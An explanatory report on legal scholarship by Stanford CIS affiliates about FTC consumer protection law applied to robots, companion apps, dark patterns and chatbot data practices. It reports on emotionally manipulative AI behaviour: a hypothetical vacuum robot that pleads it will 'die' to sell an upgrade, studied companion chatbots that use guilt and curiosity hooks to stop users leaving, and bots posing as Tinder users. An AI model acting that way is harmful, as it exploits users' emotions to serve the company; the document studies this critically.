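# Stanford CIS affiliates on deceptive robots and consumer privacy

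## Who are these scholars, and what does US consumer protection law forbid?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that protects consumers from dishonest and harmful business conduct. Its main legal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Congress wrote that ban long before companies sold household robots or chatbots, but scholars connected with the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (CIS) have argued that it can still be used to hold the makers of robots and AI products accountable.

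In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC should take the lead in regulating robots sold to consumers, because Section 5 already covers much of what can go wrong with them. Jennifer King, an information scientist, has studied how people consent to the use of their data, how interfaces manipulate them, and how AI companies use chatbot conversations to train their models. Hartzog reasons mainly from past FTC cases, while King looks at what users understand and what companies do.

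### CIS and its affiliates

Lawrence Lessig founded CIS, a technology law and policy program at Stanford Law School, in 2000. Its staff is small. Stanford CIS's *About Us* lists a faculty director, Barbara van Schewick, and an associate director, and acknowledges affiliates separately. An affiliate scholar is usually a professor at another university who also holds the Stanford title, so an affiliate's article is the author's own work and not a position of the center.

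CIS gets its money from the law school, donors, foundations and the courts, which sometimes direct part of a class-action settlement to a related cause. Some of it comes from companies whose data practices privacy scholars study. Google, Facebook and Microsoft have all made gifts, which CIS accepts only without conditions, and CIS has also received money from settlements of privacy suits against Google and Facebook.

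Hartzog was an associate professor at Samford University's Cumberland School of Law, in Alabama, when his article came out. CIS had made him an affiliate scholar in October 2012, according to Stanford CIS's *CIS Affiliates 2012-2014 Announced* (2012). He later taught at Northeastern University and is now the Andrew R. Randall Professor of Law at Boston University. Boston University's *Woodrow Hartzog* still includes the CIS title among his affiliations and lists the robots article again as a chapter in a 2025 volume on robot law.

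Unlike Hartzog, King worked at the center, where she was Director of Consumer Privacy from 2018 to 2020, according to her Stanford CIS biography. She had previously earned a doctorate at Berkeley and worked in security and product management at internet companies, including Yahoo. She then moved to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where she is Privacy and Data Policy Fellow, and she remains a non-residential fellow of CIS. Most of her work on AI therefore came after her staff job at CIS.

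Hartzog's article thanks three other scholars who often appear in the same debates. According to Stanford CIS's *Ryan Calo*, Calo was a research fellow at CIS, directed its work on privacy and robotics, and is now a professor at the University of Washington. Danielle Citron teaches at the University of Virginia School of Law. CIS named both as affiliate scholars, along with Hartzog, in its 2012 announcement, and Stanford CIS's *People* still listed all three in 2026. Margot Kaminski, a professor at the University of Colorado, is on neither list. Her University of Colorado CV lists affiliations with Yale's Information Society Project and two advocacy groups, so she counts as an interlocutor, not a CIS affiliate.

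### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", according to the text in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The original 1914 act covered only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the words about acts and practices in 1938.

Congress chose vague language on purpose. According to a 1914 House conference report that Hartzog quotes, human inventiveness in this field has no limit, so if a statute listed every known unfair practice, Congress would have to start the list again at once. The Supreme Court agreed in 1931 that the meaning of "unfair" had to emerge gradually, case by case. Hartzog takes an example from the FTC historian Chris Hoofnagle, who writes that the agency policed print advertising for its first thirty years and, when radio arrived, could pursue false claims on the air without a new law.

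Because the statute is flexible, a company cannot learn from it alone what it may do. The FTC has tried to fill the gap with policy statements, which supply the working definitions of "unfair" and "deceptive."

A deceptive practice is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The FTC (1983) set out this test in a letter to a House committee, over the dissent of two commissioners. Because the practice need only be likely to mislead, the agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. The reasonable-consumer standard protects sellers from outlandish interpretations. A baker, for example, is not liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a company targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would interpret the claim or practice,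 which could matter a good deal for toy robots and companion robots for the elderly.

"Material" means likely to affect what a person buys or does with the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about safety, cost or whether the product works. It requires no separate proof of injury, reasoning that someone who would have chosen differently without the deception has probably been harmed. True information in small type may not correct a false headline. The agency generally doesn't pursue boasts that nobody takes seriously, but it refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna because the seller had surrounded it with other inflated claims.

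An unfair practice is one that causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. It need not involve any falsehood. In its 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC explained how it reads each part:

- *Substantial injury* usually means lost money, though risks to health and safety can count as well. A small harm to a great many people may be enough. Emotional harm ordinarily is not.
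- *Countervailing benefits* include lower prices, and the FTC also weighs what a remedy would cost, down to paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.
- *Reasonable avoidance* starts from the assumption that shoppers can compare products and walk away. The agency steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that choice.

The standard example of such an obstacle comes from a case that reached a federal appeals court in 1961. Servicemen for the Holland Furnace Company took apart homeowners' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. Even a homeowner who understood this had no good alternative.

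Volvo's monster truck advertisements are an example of deception, the other kind of wrong. In the ads, a truck named "Bear Foot" drove over a row of cars and crushed the passenger compartments of all but a Volvo 240 station wagon. A print version quoted the driver as saying that the Volvo "just wouldn't give". According to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990), the ads' makers had used three Volvos with roofs reinforced first by wooden beams and later by steel, and had weakened the rival cars' roof supports. Texas sued, and the FTC brought its own case for deception. TIME reports that Volvo and its advertising agency were fined $150,000 for each ad in 1991 as a result.

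The deception test fits these facts closely. The demonstration amounted to a claim that an ordinary Volvo would survive the truck, a reasonable viewer would believe it, and roof strength affects safety. The FTC did not have to find a buyer who had been hurt. Unfairness would have been harder to prove, because the agency would have had to show substantial injury and weigh it against any benefits. Unfairness fits the furnace case better, because the homeowner would have been no better off if the servicemen had been honest.

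In the 1970s the FTC used its power over unfair practices against whatever it thought offended public policy, and Congress objected. The 1980 letter was part of the agency's retreat, and in 1994 Congress wrote into the statute the requirement to weigh injury against benefit. The FTC (2003) later judged that it had retreated too far and had almost entirely avoided the unfairness doctrine in the 1990s. A false claim about a robot is a familiar kind of case, but a robot that openly plays on its owner's affection may deceive nobody. The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness, which it has been more reluctant to use than deception.

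### Complaints and settlements as a body of law

When the FTC has reason to believe that a company is violating Section 5, and that a case would serve the public interest, it issues a complaint and sets a hearing at least thirty days later. If the FTC finds a violation after the hearing, it orders the company to stop. The company then has sixty days to ask a federal court of appeals to set the order aside, and the court must accept the FTC's findings of fact if evidence supports them. For violating a final order, the statute sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a new one.

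Few privacy cases go through all these steps, because companies usually settle. The main record of what the FTC considers illegal therefore consists of complaints and agreed orders, with very few court opinions. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Hartzog and his frequent co-author Daniel Solove argued that this record works much like common law, the law that judges build up one decision at a time, because the FTC stays consistent with its earlier complaints and companies' lawyers treat those complaints as precedents. A firm that wants to know whether its data security is adequate can look at what the agency has called inadequate before.

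This is persuasive as an account of how lawyers behave, but less convincing as an account of what the law is. Hartzog notes that the complaints are not binding in the way judicial opinions are. A company may settle because fighting would cost more than complying with the order, even if it might have won. A common-law rule has usually survived argument from both sides before a judge, but many of the FTC's theories have never been tested that way. Justin Hurwitz, a critic Hartzog cites, called the result "UnCommon Law". The record on privacy is also fairly thin. Hartzog put the number of privacy complaints at ten to fifteen a year, most of them against the worst offenders, so conduct the FTC has never challenged may still be unlawful.

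The FTC has no authority over some organizations. Hartzog lists non-profits and common carriers, which are businesses, such as telephone companies, that carry messages or goods for the public. The statute also exempts airlines, banks, savings and loan institutions and federal credit unions, which have their own regulators. Because Section 5 concerns commerce, the FTC also cannot pursue a private individual who harms someone outside of business. It could not charge someone who flies a camera drone past a neighbor's bedroom for personal amusement, but it might have a case against the manufacturer if the company had sold the drone for spying.

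### Notice and consent

Section 5 contains no rules about personal data. What has grown up around it is notice and consent, the US approach to privacy in which a company publishes its data practices and the law treats people who use the service as having agreed. (Hartzog uses the older label "notice and choice".)

The United States relies on this approach largely because it lacks a general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws on particular kinds of data, such as medical records and information that websites collect from children. As the web became commercial in the 1990s, the FTC preferred to let industry regulate itself, and in 1999 it told Congress that a law on online privacy was "not appropriate at this time". In July 2024 Calo was still urging a Senate committee to support a comprehensive privacy law.

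Without such a law, the FTC can most easily bring a privacy case when a company breaks a promise. A privacy policy is a statement to consumers, so a company that doesn't follow its policy may have committed a deceptive practice. In 2013 the agency charged the developer of a phone flashlight app on this theory. The app gave people an option not to share their information, but shared it automatically whatever they chose.

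This arrangement rewards companies for drafting carefully more than for collecting less data. A company that promises little and describes broad uses of data somewhere in a long document has few promises to break. The deception test limits this tactic somewhat, because fine print does not always correct a misleading overall impression. The unfairness test could in principle also cover harmful practices that a company discloses. But the company can respond that its users read the notice, or could have read it, and went ahead, so they might reasonably have avoided any injury.

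That answer works only to the extent that people can understand such notices and realistically refuse. Hartzog thought in 2015 that the law relied on notice for more than it could achieve, and he hoped that robots might warn people in better ways, with a red light or a raised palm. King has gone further and looked for alternatives to notice and consent, in work with the World Economic Forum that Stanford University's *Jennifer King* lists among her recent research.

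## How can a robot deceive or exploit its owner?

Hartzog starts from a definition by the scholars Neil Richards and William Smart, who describe a robot as a constructed system that shows physical and mental agency but is not alive. He widens it to include software bots and machines that a person controls remotely, because they raise many of the same consumer protection problems. He sorts the problem cases into five groups.

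### The five groups

*Scambots and decepticons* are robots that help a company cheat people, or that mislead people themselves. Buyers are easy to fool because much of what they believe about robots comes from films and books. Some sellers speed up their demonstration videos or show features that do not exist yet. Robotbase, a start-up raising money on Kickstarter, published a video that showed its "Personal Robot" using advanced speech recognition it did not yet have. The chief executive admitted that the video was not an actual demonstration. Hartzog compares such videos to the Volvo case and to a 1970 case against Campbell's, which had put marbles in the bottom of a soup bowl to make the soup look as if it had more vegetables. This is the strongest part of his article, because the law on rigged demonstrations applies to robots in the same way as to other products.

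It is less settled whether a Wizard-of-Oz setup, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself, is deceptive. People may tell the robot things they would never tell a stranger because they don't know a person is listening. Hartzog asks whether this resembles pretexting, which the FTC treats as deceptive. A pretexter might call a bank, pretend to be the account holder and sell whatever the bank reveals. The robot case may be simpler, because the hidden operator deceives the same person whose secrets are revealed, while a pretexter deceives the bank and harms its customer.

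*Spybots* collect information. A home robot needs cameras and other sensors to do its job, and it works in rooms that few outsiders see. Hartzog's example is Boxie, a cute robot that MIT researchers designed to coax stories out of people. He compares it to the FTC's spyware cases. CyberSpy sold monitoring software and showed customers how to install it on other people's computers. Several other companies used a program with a "Detective Mode", which displayed a fake registration page to collect personal details. The FTC reasoned that consumers could not reasonably avoid surveillance they could not see.

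Boxie doesn't fit these precedents well because it told people that it came from the MIT Media Lab and was making a movie. It also had a green button for taking part and a red one for sending it away. The spyware cases would apply more naturally to a robot shop assistant that charmed customers while secretly recording their faces.

Frostwire's file-sharing software made downloaded files public by default and kept sharing some older files even after users turned the setting off. In its case against the company, the FTC called the interface deceptive. It also called the defaults unfair, because people who wanted to keep many existing files private had to uncheck boxes one file at a time. A robot maker could face the same charge over a camera that uploads video until the owner finds the setting to stop it.

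*Nudgebots* steer what people buy, do or disclose. Bots on the dating app Tinder posed as users, chatted about recovering from the night before and recommended a phone game. They lied, so the deception test covers them. But a robot can also pressure people without lying. Hartzog calls nudgebots the "murkiest" area for the FTC. The nearest precedents involve high-pressure selling. In one, a dance studio's teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they signed a contract.

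*Autobots* make automated decisions, for example by scoring or ranking people. Hartzog cites no comparable FTC case and concedes that Section 5 alone is a poor tool for many of the social justice questions that algorithms raise. *Cyborgs* are people with implanted devices. While Dick Cheney was vice president, his doctor had the wireless function of his heart implant disabled, apparently to prevent hacking. The precedent is the FTC's case over the Gut Buster, an exercise device whose spring could snap and injure the user. The FTC charged that failing to warn buyers was unfair. The case supports a duty to warn about physical danger, though the Food and Drug Administration would also have authority over a hacked implant.

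### The vacuum cleaner that says it will die

Hartzog's family named their Roomba robot vacuum Rocco. He imagines a less scrupulous company selling a later model with a cute face, a voice and a personality. The robot asks the family how they are feeling and jokes about its job, and over the years they become attached to it. One day it starts to sputter, looks up at him, calls him "Daddy" and says between coughs that it will die unless he buys a software upgrade.

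His article and the FTC's policy statements contain most of what is needed to apply the legal tests to the example step by step, though he does not do so himself.

Under the deception test, the FTC would probably focus on the practical message that the vacuum cleaner will stop working without the upgrade, since no reasonable adult thinks it can literally die. If that message is false and the company programmed a working machine to cough, deception would be easy to establish. The FTC would presume that a claim about whether the product works is material, and the coughing is a rigged demonstration. A small child might believe that the machine could die, which would matter if the company had aimed the plea at children.

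If the plea is instead true and the old software is about to stop working, a deception case would have to rest on something the company left out. Failing to mention at the time of sale that Rocco would need paid upgrades is a fairly ordinary omission about cost. Hartzog also raises the less ordinary question of whether the maker must reveal that it designed Rocco to form an emotional attachment, but he leaves it open. If the company had clearly disclosed both facts before the sale, the FTC would have little left to call deceptive and would have to show unfairness, which has three parts.

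The price of the upgrade is the clearest injury, because the FTC's statement on unfairness gives coerced purchases of unwanted goods as an example of monetary harm. The upgrade may be cheap, but one design decision affects every Rocco the company sells, so small losses could add up to a substantial injury. A family that refuses to pay has a weaker case, because it loses only an old vacuum cleaner and the child's grief would not ordinarily count. Hartzog sees possible support for counting it in the Wyndham data security case, where a federal judge wrote in 2014 that she was not convinced Section 5 excludes non-monetary harm. But she did not need to decide the point, so the ruling is a weak basis for a case about grief.

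The hardest part is showing that the father could not reasonably avoid the injury, because he can simply say no. The FTC would need to point to an obstacle to free choice, and his affection for Rocco might be one. The company has cultivated that affection for years inside the home, and no competitor sells Rocco. But he is under far less pressure than Holland Furnace's customers were, and plenty of lawful advertising appeals to the emotions. The answer may depend on the owner. The FTC has described undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients, as unfair, and a lonely elderly owner is closer to that example than a law professor who recognizes the trick.

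The company could cite the better software and the pleasure of owning a lively robot as countervailing benefits. But the FTC could preserve both by prohibiting only the robot's plea to buy the upgrade. The company could still sell the upgrade with a plain message in an app, so this part of the test probably favors the agency.

A false plea would therefore very likely be illegal. The legality of a true plea depends mainly on whether affection can make a purchase hard to avoid, and Hartzog cites no precedent that resolves this.

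### Three tools

Hartzog would have the FTC begin with disclosure. The agency already judges notices by their prominence, wording, placement and closeness to the claim they qualify. A robot can sense its surroundings, so it could improve on a printed notice by giving the warning itself when it matters.

Disclosure may achieve little in Rocco's case, though. It can correct a false belief, but people who know that a robot is a machine still grow fond of it. Hartzog quotes the robot ethicist Kate Darling on a US Army test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge knew it was a robot, but he called off the test as inhumane because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg.

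*Rules on design* go further, because they can forbid the plea itself. The FTC used this approach against Sony BMG, whose music CDs installed copy-protection software that buyers could not find or remove with reasonable effort. Trying to remove it disabled the CD drive. A company can also be liable for giving others the means to cause harm. The FTC charged DesignerWare, which created and licensed Detective Mode, and the companies that used it. On that theory, a firm that sold pleading software to vacuum makers could be liable along with the makers. The FTC has used the theory only occasionally, and Hartzog expects it to reach robot companies only in extreme cases.

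*Required security procedures* need the least adaptation, because a robot that leaks video from a bedroom raises much the same issue as a baby monitor that does. By 2015 the FTC had filed more than fifty data security complaints in fifteen years, including one against TRENDnet, whose internet-connected baby monitors had been open to intruders. In its privacy orders, the FTC has required companies to put an employee in charge, assess risks and regularly revise their safeguards.

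### What happened with robots on the market

Ten years later Hartzog helped test how far sellers of social robots keep their promises. Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Promises, Promises*, a study he co-wrote, examined four robots:

| Robot | Price | Intended users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilik | $139 | General | Worked after initial problems |
| Miko 3 | $250 | Children | Worked |
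| Vector 2.0 | $399 | General | Never worked |
| Moxie | $800 | Children | Worked after initial problems; maker announced its shutdown in December 2024 |

The researchers collected 174 claims from packaging, manuals and product pages. They excluded all claims about Vector and any they could not check in a laboratory, then tested the remaining 64. They confirmed all but one, a "secret adventure" on Miko that they could not reliably unlock.

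This 98 percent success rate suggests that outright lies about features were rare, but the test was lenient. The researchers spent no more than a few minutes on each claim and gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt. They also did not test the claims that matter most to a parent, such as the claim that Moxie improves social skills. The FTC's advertising rules require a company to have evidence for such a claim before making it.

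The consumer reviews were less favorable. Of 168 reviews from 2024, 120 contained a complaint and 102 contained some praise. Forty-four described robots that would not start, update, charge or connect, and another 44 described robots that did less than expected. Eighteen Vector reviewers, over 60 percent of the total for that robot, could not use it at all. People with complaints are more likely to write reviews, so these figures do not measure how often the robots fail. Still, Vector's product page listed it as sold out without mentioning that it had lost functions, and the deception test covers this kind of omission.

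Eilik comes closest to Rocco. According to its marketing, Eilik "loves to play with his own kind" and can do only limited things alone, and buyers are encouraged to get three or more. Gunawan and colleagues were more critical of the user guide, which listed fourteen features together although four required additional robots. This is an ordinary case of misleading presentation, which the FTC could address without a theory of emotional manipulation.

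Moxie's owners faced something like the death of a robot. Its maker, Embodied, gave them only days' notice of the shutdown, and videos of distressed children spread online. The company wrote a letter from Moxie's fictional world to help parents explain the loss to their children, and it later released an update that might allow the robot to run without the company's servers. The precedents on sales pressure would not help the owners, because nobody was using the children's grief to make a sale. The parents' clearest legal injury was the loss of an $800 product, and the FTC ordinarily does not count emotional harm like the children's distress.

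### Companion apps that do not want users to leave

Better evidence on emotional pressure comes from software. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and coded the replies for manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

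The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The wellness app Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and the share across all six apps is 31 percent. The replies came from the actual apps, but the users were simulated. The audit also cannot show whether the companies intended the behavior or it arose in the models some other way.

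De Freitas and colleagues tested such replies by having 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies increased engagement. The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. In a follow-up experiment, the curiosity hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic, at least, works without the years of attachment that Rocco had.

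In an unfairness case, users' lack of enjoyment weakens any claim that the tactic benefits them. But the measured injury is about eighty seconds per person, and users can close the app. The FTC would have to add up small losses across a very large number of people, or show that the extra time leads to spending or harms vulnerable users, which this experiment did not measure.

The agency also can't count on complaints to find the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated the company. Clingy or coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app, criticize it publicly and hold the company liable. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these, even though people recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

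### Robots with a person behind them

The Wizard-of-Oz setup has become a way to sell home robots. NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee operates it through a virtual reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that the first American homes would get NEO at the end of 2026 and that operators would control it at first.

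Unlike the operator in Hartzog's example, NEO's operator is not hidden from the buyer. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X asks people who order NEO to agree that operators may look into their homes. Owners decide when an operator can take over, and they can blur people in the picture or mark rooms as off limits. These terms make a comparison with pretexting hard to justify.

The advertising is more open to question. The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with ‘expert mode’ feature* quotes a 1X vice president in the launch video telling viewers to give NEO a list of chores and let it do the rest. The NESS (2025) quotes the company's website as promising that NEO "works autonomously by default", with an expert available for any chore it does not know. Yet the chief executive acknowledged to reporters that operators would do most of the work at first. Whether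 a robot can do the housework by itself is surely material to someone paying $20,000. The FTC would look at the overall impression the advertising gives, and 1X could answer that the website mentions the experts in the sentence after its claim of autonomy.

The buyer's agreement also doesn't inform guests or children, who would have to rely on the robot for a warning, much as Hartzog suggested. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, writes that a small light on NEO's ear glows when someone is watching, but a visitor would have to know what it means.

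## What did Jennifer King find about consent, interface design and chatbot data?

Nudgebots are a hard case for Hartzog because a robot can pressure its owner without lying. King has studied the same problem on screens, in dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, pressure or trick people into choices that serve the company at their expense. For example, a shop's website may run a countdown timer that restarts whenever the page reloads, or a subscription service may hide the way to cancel.

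### California's test of effect

In *Regulating Privacy Dark Patterns in Practice* (2021), King and the independent researcher Adriana Stephan analyzed the California Privacy Rights Act, the first US law to regulate dark patterns explicitly. Voters had approved the act in 2020 as an update to the state's 2018 consumer privacy law. The act defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". Agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

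A regulator applying this definition needs evidence of how the design affects users, but doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to trick them. King and Stephan recommend the definition to other lawmakers for that reason. Intent can be hard to find in a company that relies on A/B testing, where different users see different versions of a page and the company keeps the one that performs best. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Can’t Unsubscribe?* (2021), King warned that machine learning models can now generate and test thousands of versions. If they optimize for clicks, they are likely to produce manipulative designs even if nobody asks for them.

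Section 5 does not require proof of intent either. The bigger difference is that California's definition does not require a misleading claim or a substantial injury.

King and Stephan argue that many dark patterns do not rely on deception. In *Dark Patterns & Manipulative Design*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, King (2022) distinguished three kinds of influence. Deception creates a false belief. Coercion narrows people's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Reminds Us That Dark Patterns Are Illegal* reproduces the regulator's own example of a bad design, a request to sell personal information that offers only "yes" and "ask me later". This design gives users no way to refuse, even though it tells them nothing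 false.

King and Stephan therefore want lawmakers to extend the FTC's authority to coercion and manipulation. The gap in that authority is probably narrower than their proposal suggests, because the unfairness test already covers some coercion, as the Holland Furnace case shows. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) also points to the agency's recent use of unfairness against dark patterns. The FTC still has trouble reaching manipulation that costs each person little or no money, as in many privacy cases.

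King and Stephan also recommend performance-based standards, which set a result that a design must achieve and leave the company to decide how. The legal scholar Lauren Willis had developed the idea for consumer law generally, proposing in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* to measure whether customers understand a transaction or use a product in a way that suits them. Under a privacy standard of this kind, a company might have to show that most users can correctly state what will happen to their data after they click "accept", so a complete notice that nobody understands would not be enough.

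Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, suggested using the companies' own method to set a numerical limit. If 30 percent of people accept a plainly worded request and 80 percent accept the company's version, the difference estimates how much the design changed their decisions. The law could prohibit designs for which that difference exceeds some threshold, though someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide which version counts as neutral. King told the California regulator that it would need to hire people who could make such measurements. It is also unclear how much regulators would rely on the results, since *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (2025) describes the influence of scientific evidence on their dark pattern decisions as unknown.

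### Why AI training strains consent

California's rule improves how choices are presented but still leaves each person to make them. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt (2024) argued that individual rights cannot contain the AI industry's demand for data. Most privacy laws descend from the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles from the early 1970s. The principles' drafters assumed that the state needed records about its citizens, so they focused on handling data fairly and largely accepted its collection. King and Meinhardt proposed that companies collect data only from people who actively agree, that developers account for where their training data comes from, and that policymakers support intermediaries and software that can exercise people's rights automatically.

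Two principles from that tradition apply directly to AI training. Data minimization means that a company collects only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means that it uses the data only for that purpose. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, the company needs the message to answer. Training a later model on the message is a different purpose, which is not necessary for answering the question.

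A company can get around both principles by stating its purpose broadly. If it collects chats "to improve our services", nearly any later use fits that purpose and nearly every message is useful for it. California law includes both principles, but a regulator would struggle to enforce them against a company that builds its product from as much data as possible.

### The policies of six chatbot developers

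To learn what companies disclose about this, King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find the policies a new user would see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

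They concluded that all six developers appear to train AI models on people's chats by default, unless users find a setting and refuse. Anthropic was an exception in May 2025, when it trained only on the chats of users who had explicitly agreed. It announced in August that it would reverse this, and the study's count reflects the new policy. Business customers' chats are generally excluded from training unless the customers choose otherwise.

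The researchers' summary table gives a more cautious picture than their text:

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Offers a way to refuse | Keeps chats indefinitely | Accepts users aged 13 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
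| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amazon's written policies do not mention training on chats. The researchers included Amazon among the six because its Nova chatbot displays a notice that the company may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The evidence for Amazon is therefore weaker than for the others, though the notice is fairly clear.

The disagreement about refusal is harder to resolve. The table lists Google as offering a way to refuse, but in the text the researchers group Google with Meta as companies that offer no clear way to do so. King later told Congress that at least two developers did not appear to let customers refuse, but she did not name them.

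The researchers write that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their table lists only three that do. Both can be true if the table gives the general rule and the text includes the exceptions. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, or three years if a human reviewer had seen them. Anthropic kept chats for thirty days if the user had refused to let them be used for training, and for five years otherwise.

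The companies treated children's chats differently. Anthropic did not accept users under eighteen, although it did not verify ages. Microsoft accepted them but said it did not train on their data. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not address the point, so the researchers inferred that they probably treated teenagers like adults. The researchers therefore counted these three companies and Google as apparently training on children's chats. The inference about Amazon is shaky, because the study's table records it as not accepting teenagers at all.

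Only Microsoft said it removes identifying details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. Other companies may do so without disclosing it. Even careful removal would leave much personal information in the chats, because a conversation can reveal what illness someone has and how they contracted it.

This evidence comes from the companies' documents, and the researchers could not see what the companies did with the chats. They took phrases such as "may use" to mean that a company does use the data unless it says otherwise. That is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to type, but it does not establish that a particular chat was used to train a particular model. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about whether some companies train on uploaded files and images. Still, five researchers had trouble working out the rules and needed six documents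 for OpenAI alone, so an ordinary user who supposedly consented by reading the policies would have done no better.

The companies have kept changing their practices. Besides Anthropic's reversal, King and Saade report in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) that Meta now uses chatbot conversations to target advertising on its social networks. In March 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements based on the content of a chat.

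### "Improve the model for everyone"

In the version that King and colleagues examined, OpenAI's setting for allowing model training was on until the user turned it off. It was labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and the explanation told users that allowing training "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues call this guiltshaming, because a person who refuses seems to be letting other people down. They do not apply the legal tests to the setting, but their findings make it possible to do so.

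It would probably survive the deception test. The explanation stated that the user's content would train OpenAI's models, and the claim that training improves the product is likely true, even if one person's chats make no noticeable difference. The FTC would have a better argument about omissions. A user who never opens the settings does not see the explanation, and might reasonably assume that a conversation about a medical problem stays private. OpenAI would answer that it disclosed the practice in its policies. The case would then depend on whether a disclosure spread over several documents corrects the impression of privacy that the chat window creates.

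The unfairness test is harder for the FTC to meet. The loss of privacy has no obvious price, and the risk of a leak is hard to quantify. Language models can memorize and repeat parts of their training data, but *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) acknowledges that researchers had so far demonstrated this with text from the web, not with chats. OpenAI could also argue that users can avoid the injury by changing one setting. The FTC did call defaults unfair in the Frostwire case, but Frostwire's users had to protect their files one at a time.

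California's definition fits the setting much better because the regulator would not have to show a falsehood or an injury. One of the questions it tells businesses to ask is whether saying "no" takes longer than saying "yes", and here "yes" takes no steps. To show a substantial effect, the regulator could compare the share of users who leave the setting on with the share who agree when they see a neutral question and two equal buttons. King and colleagues relied on general research showing that most people keep the default they are given, and did not run that experiment.

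But the California rule may not apply. It concerns designs that obtain consent or obstruct a legal right, and King called the state's rules "very narrow" in 2021. The law lets people stop a company from selling their data, but the rights that King and colleagues list include no general right to stop a company from training its own model on that data. The closest is the right to limit the use of sensitive information, which might cover a chat about health. OpenAI could therefore argue that it never needed consent. That argument would be weaker if the regulator decided that training goes beyond the purpose for which people shared their chats.

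Even where California's rules clearly apply, many companies ignore them. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) studied data brokers, companies that buy and sell information about people who are not their customers. Of the 522 brokers registered with the state, only 9 percent published all the required figures on the privacy requests they had received. The researchers also examined how 250 of the brokers handle such requests and found that 43 percent made it impossible to exercise every right the law grants, while 64 percent had at least one feature that made the process substantially harder. One broker required people to solve eight CAPTCHAs (puzzles used to screen out bots), including some math problems. Data brokers have even less reason than chatbot companies to please the people whose data they hold. But if many companies ignore a clear legal duty, a contestable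 one is unlikely to change much by itself.

### The case for training on real chats

Developers have a serious argument for using these conversations. In a policy quoted by King and colleagues, Microsoft says that real consumer data makes its Copilot chatbot more reliable and relevant, and that a wider range of conversations helps the model with regional languages and cultural references. This is plausible, since published text does not show a company how people phrase their requests or where the answers fail them. A model trained only on volunteers' chats might also serve everybody else less well.

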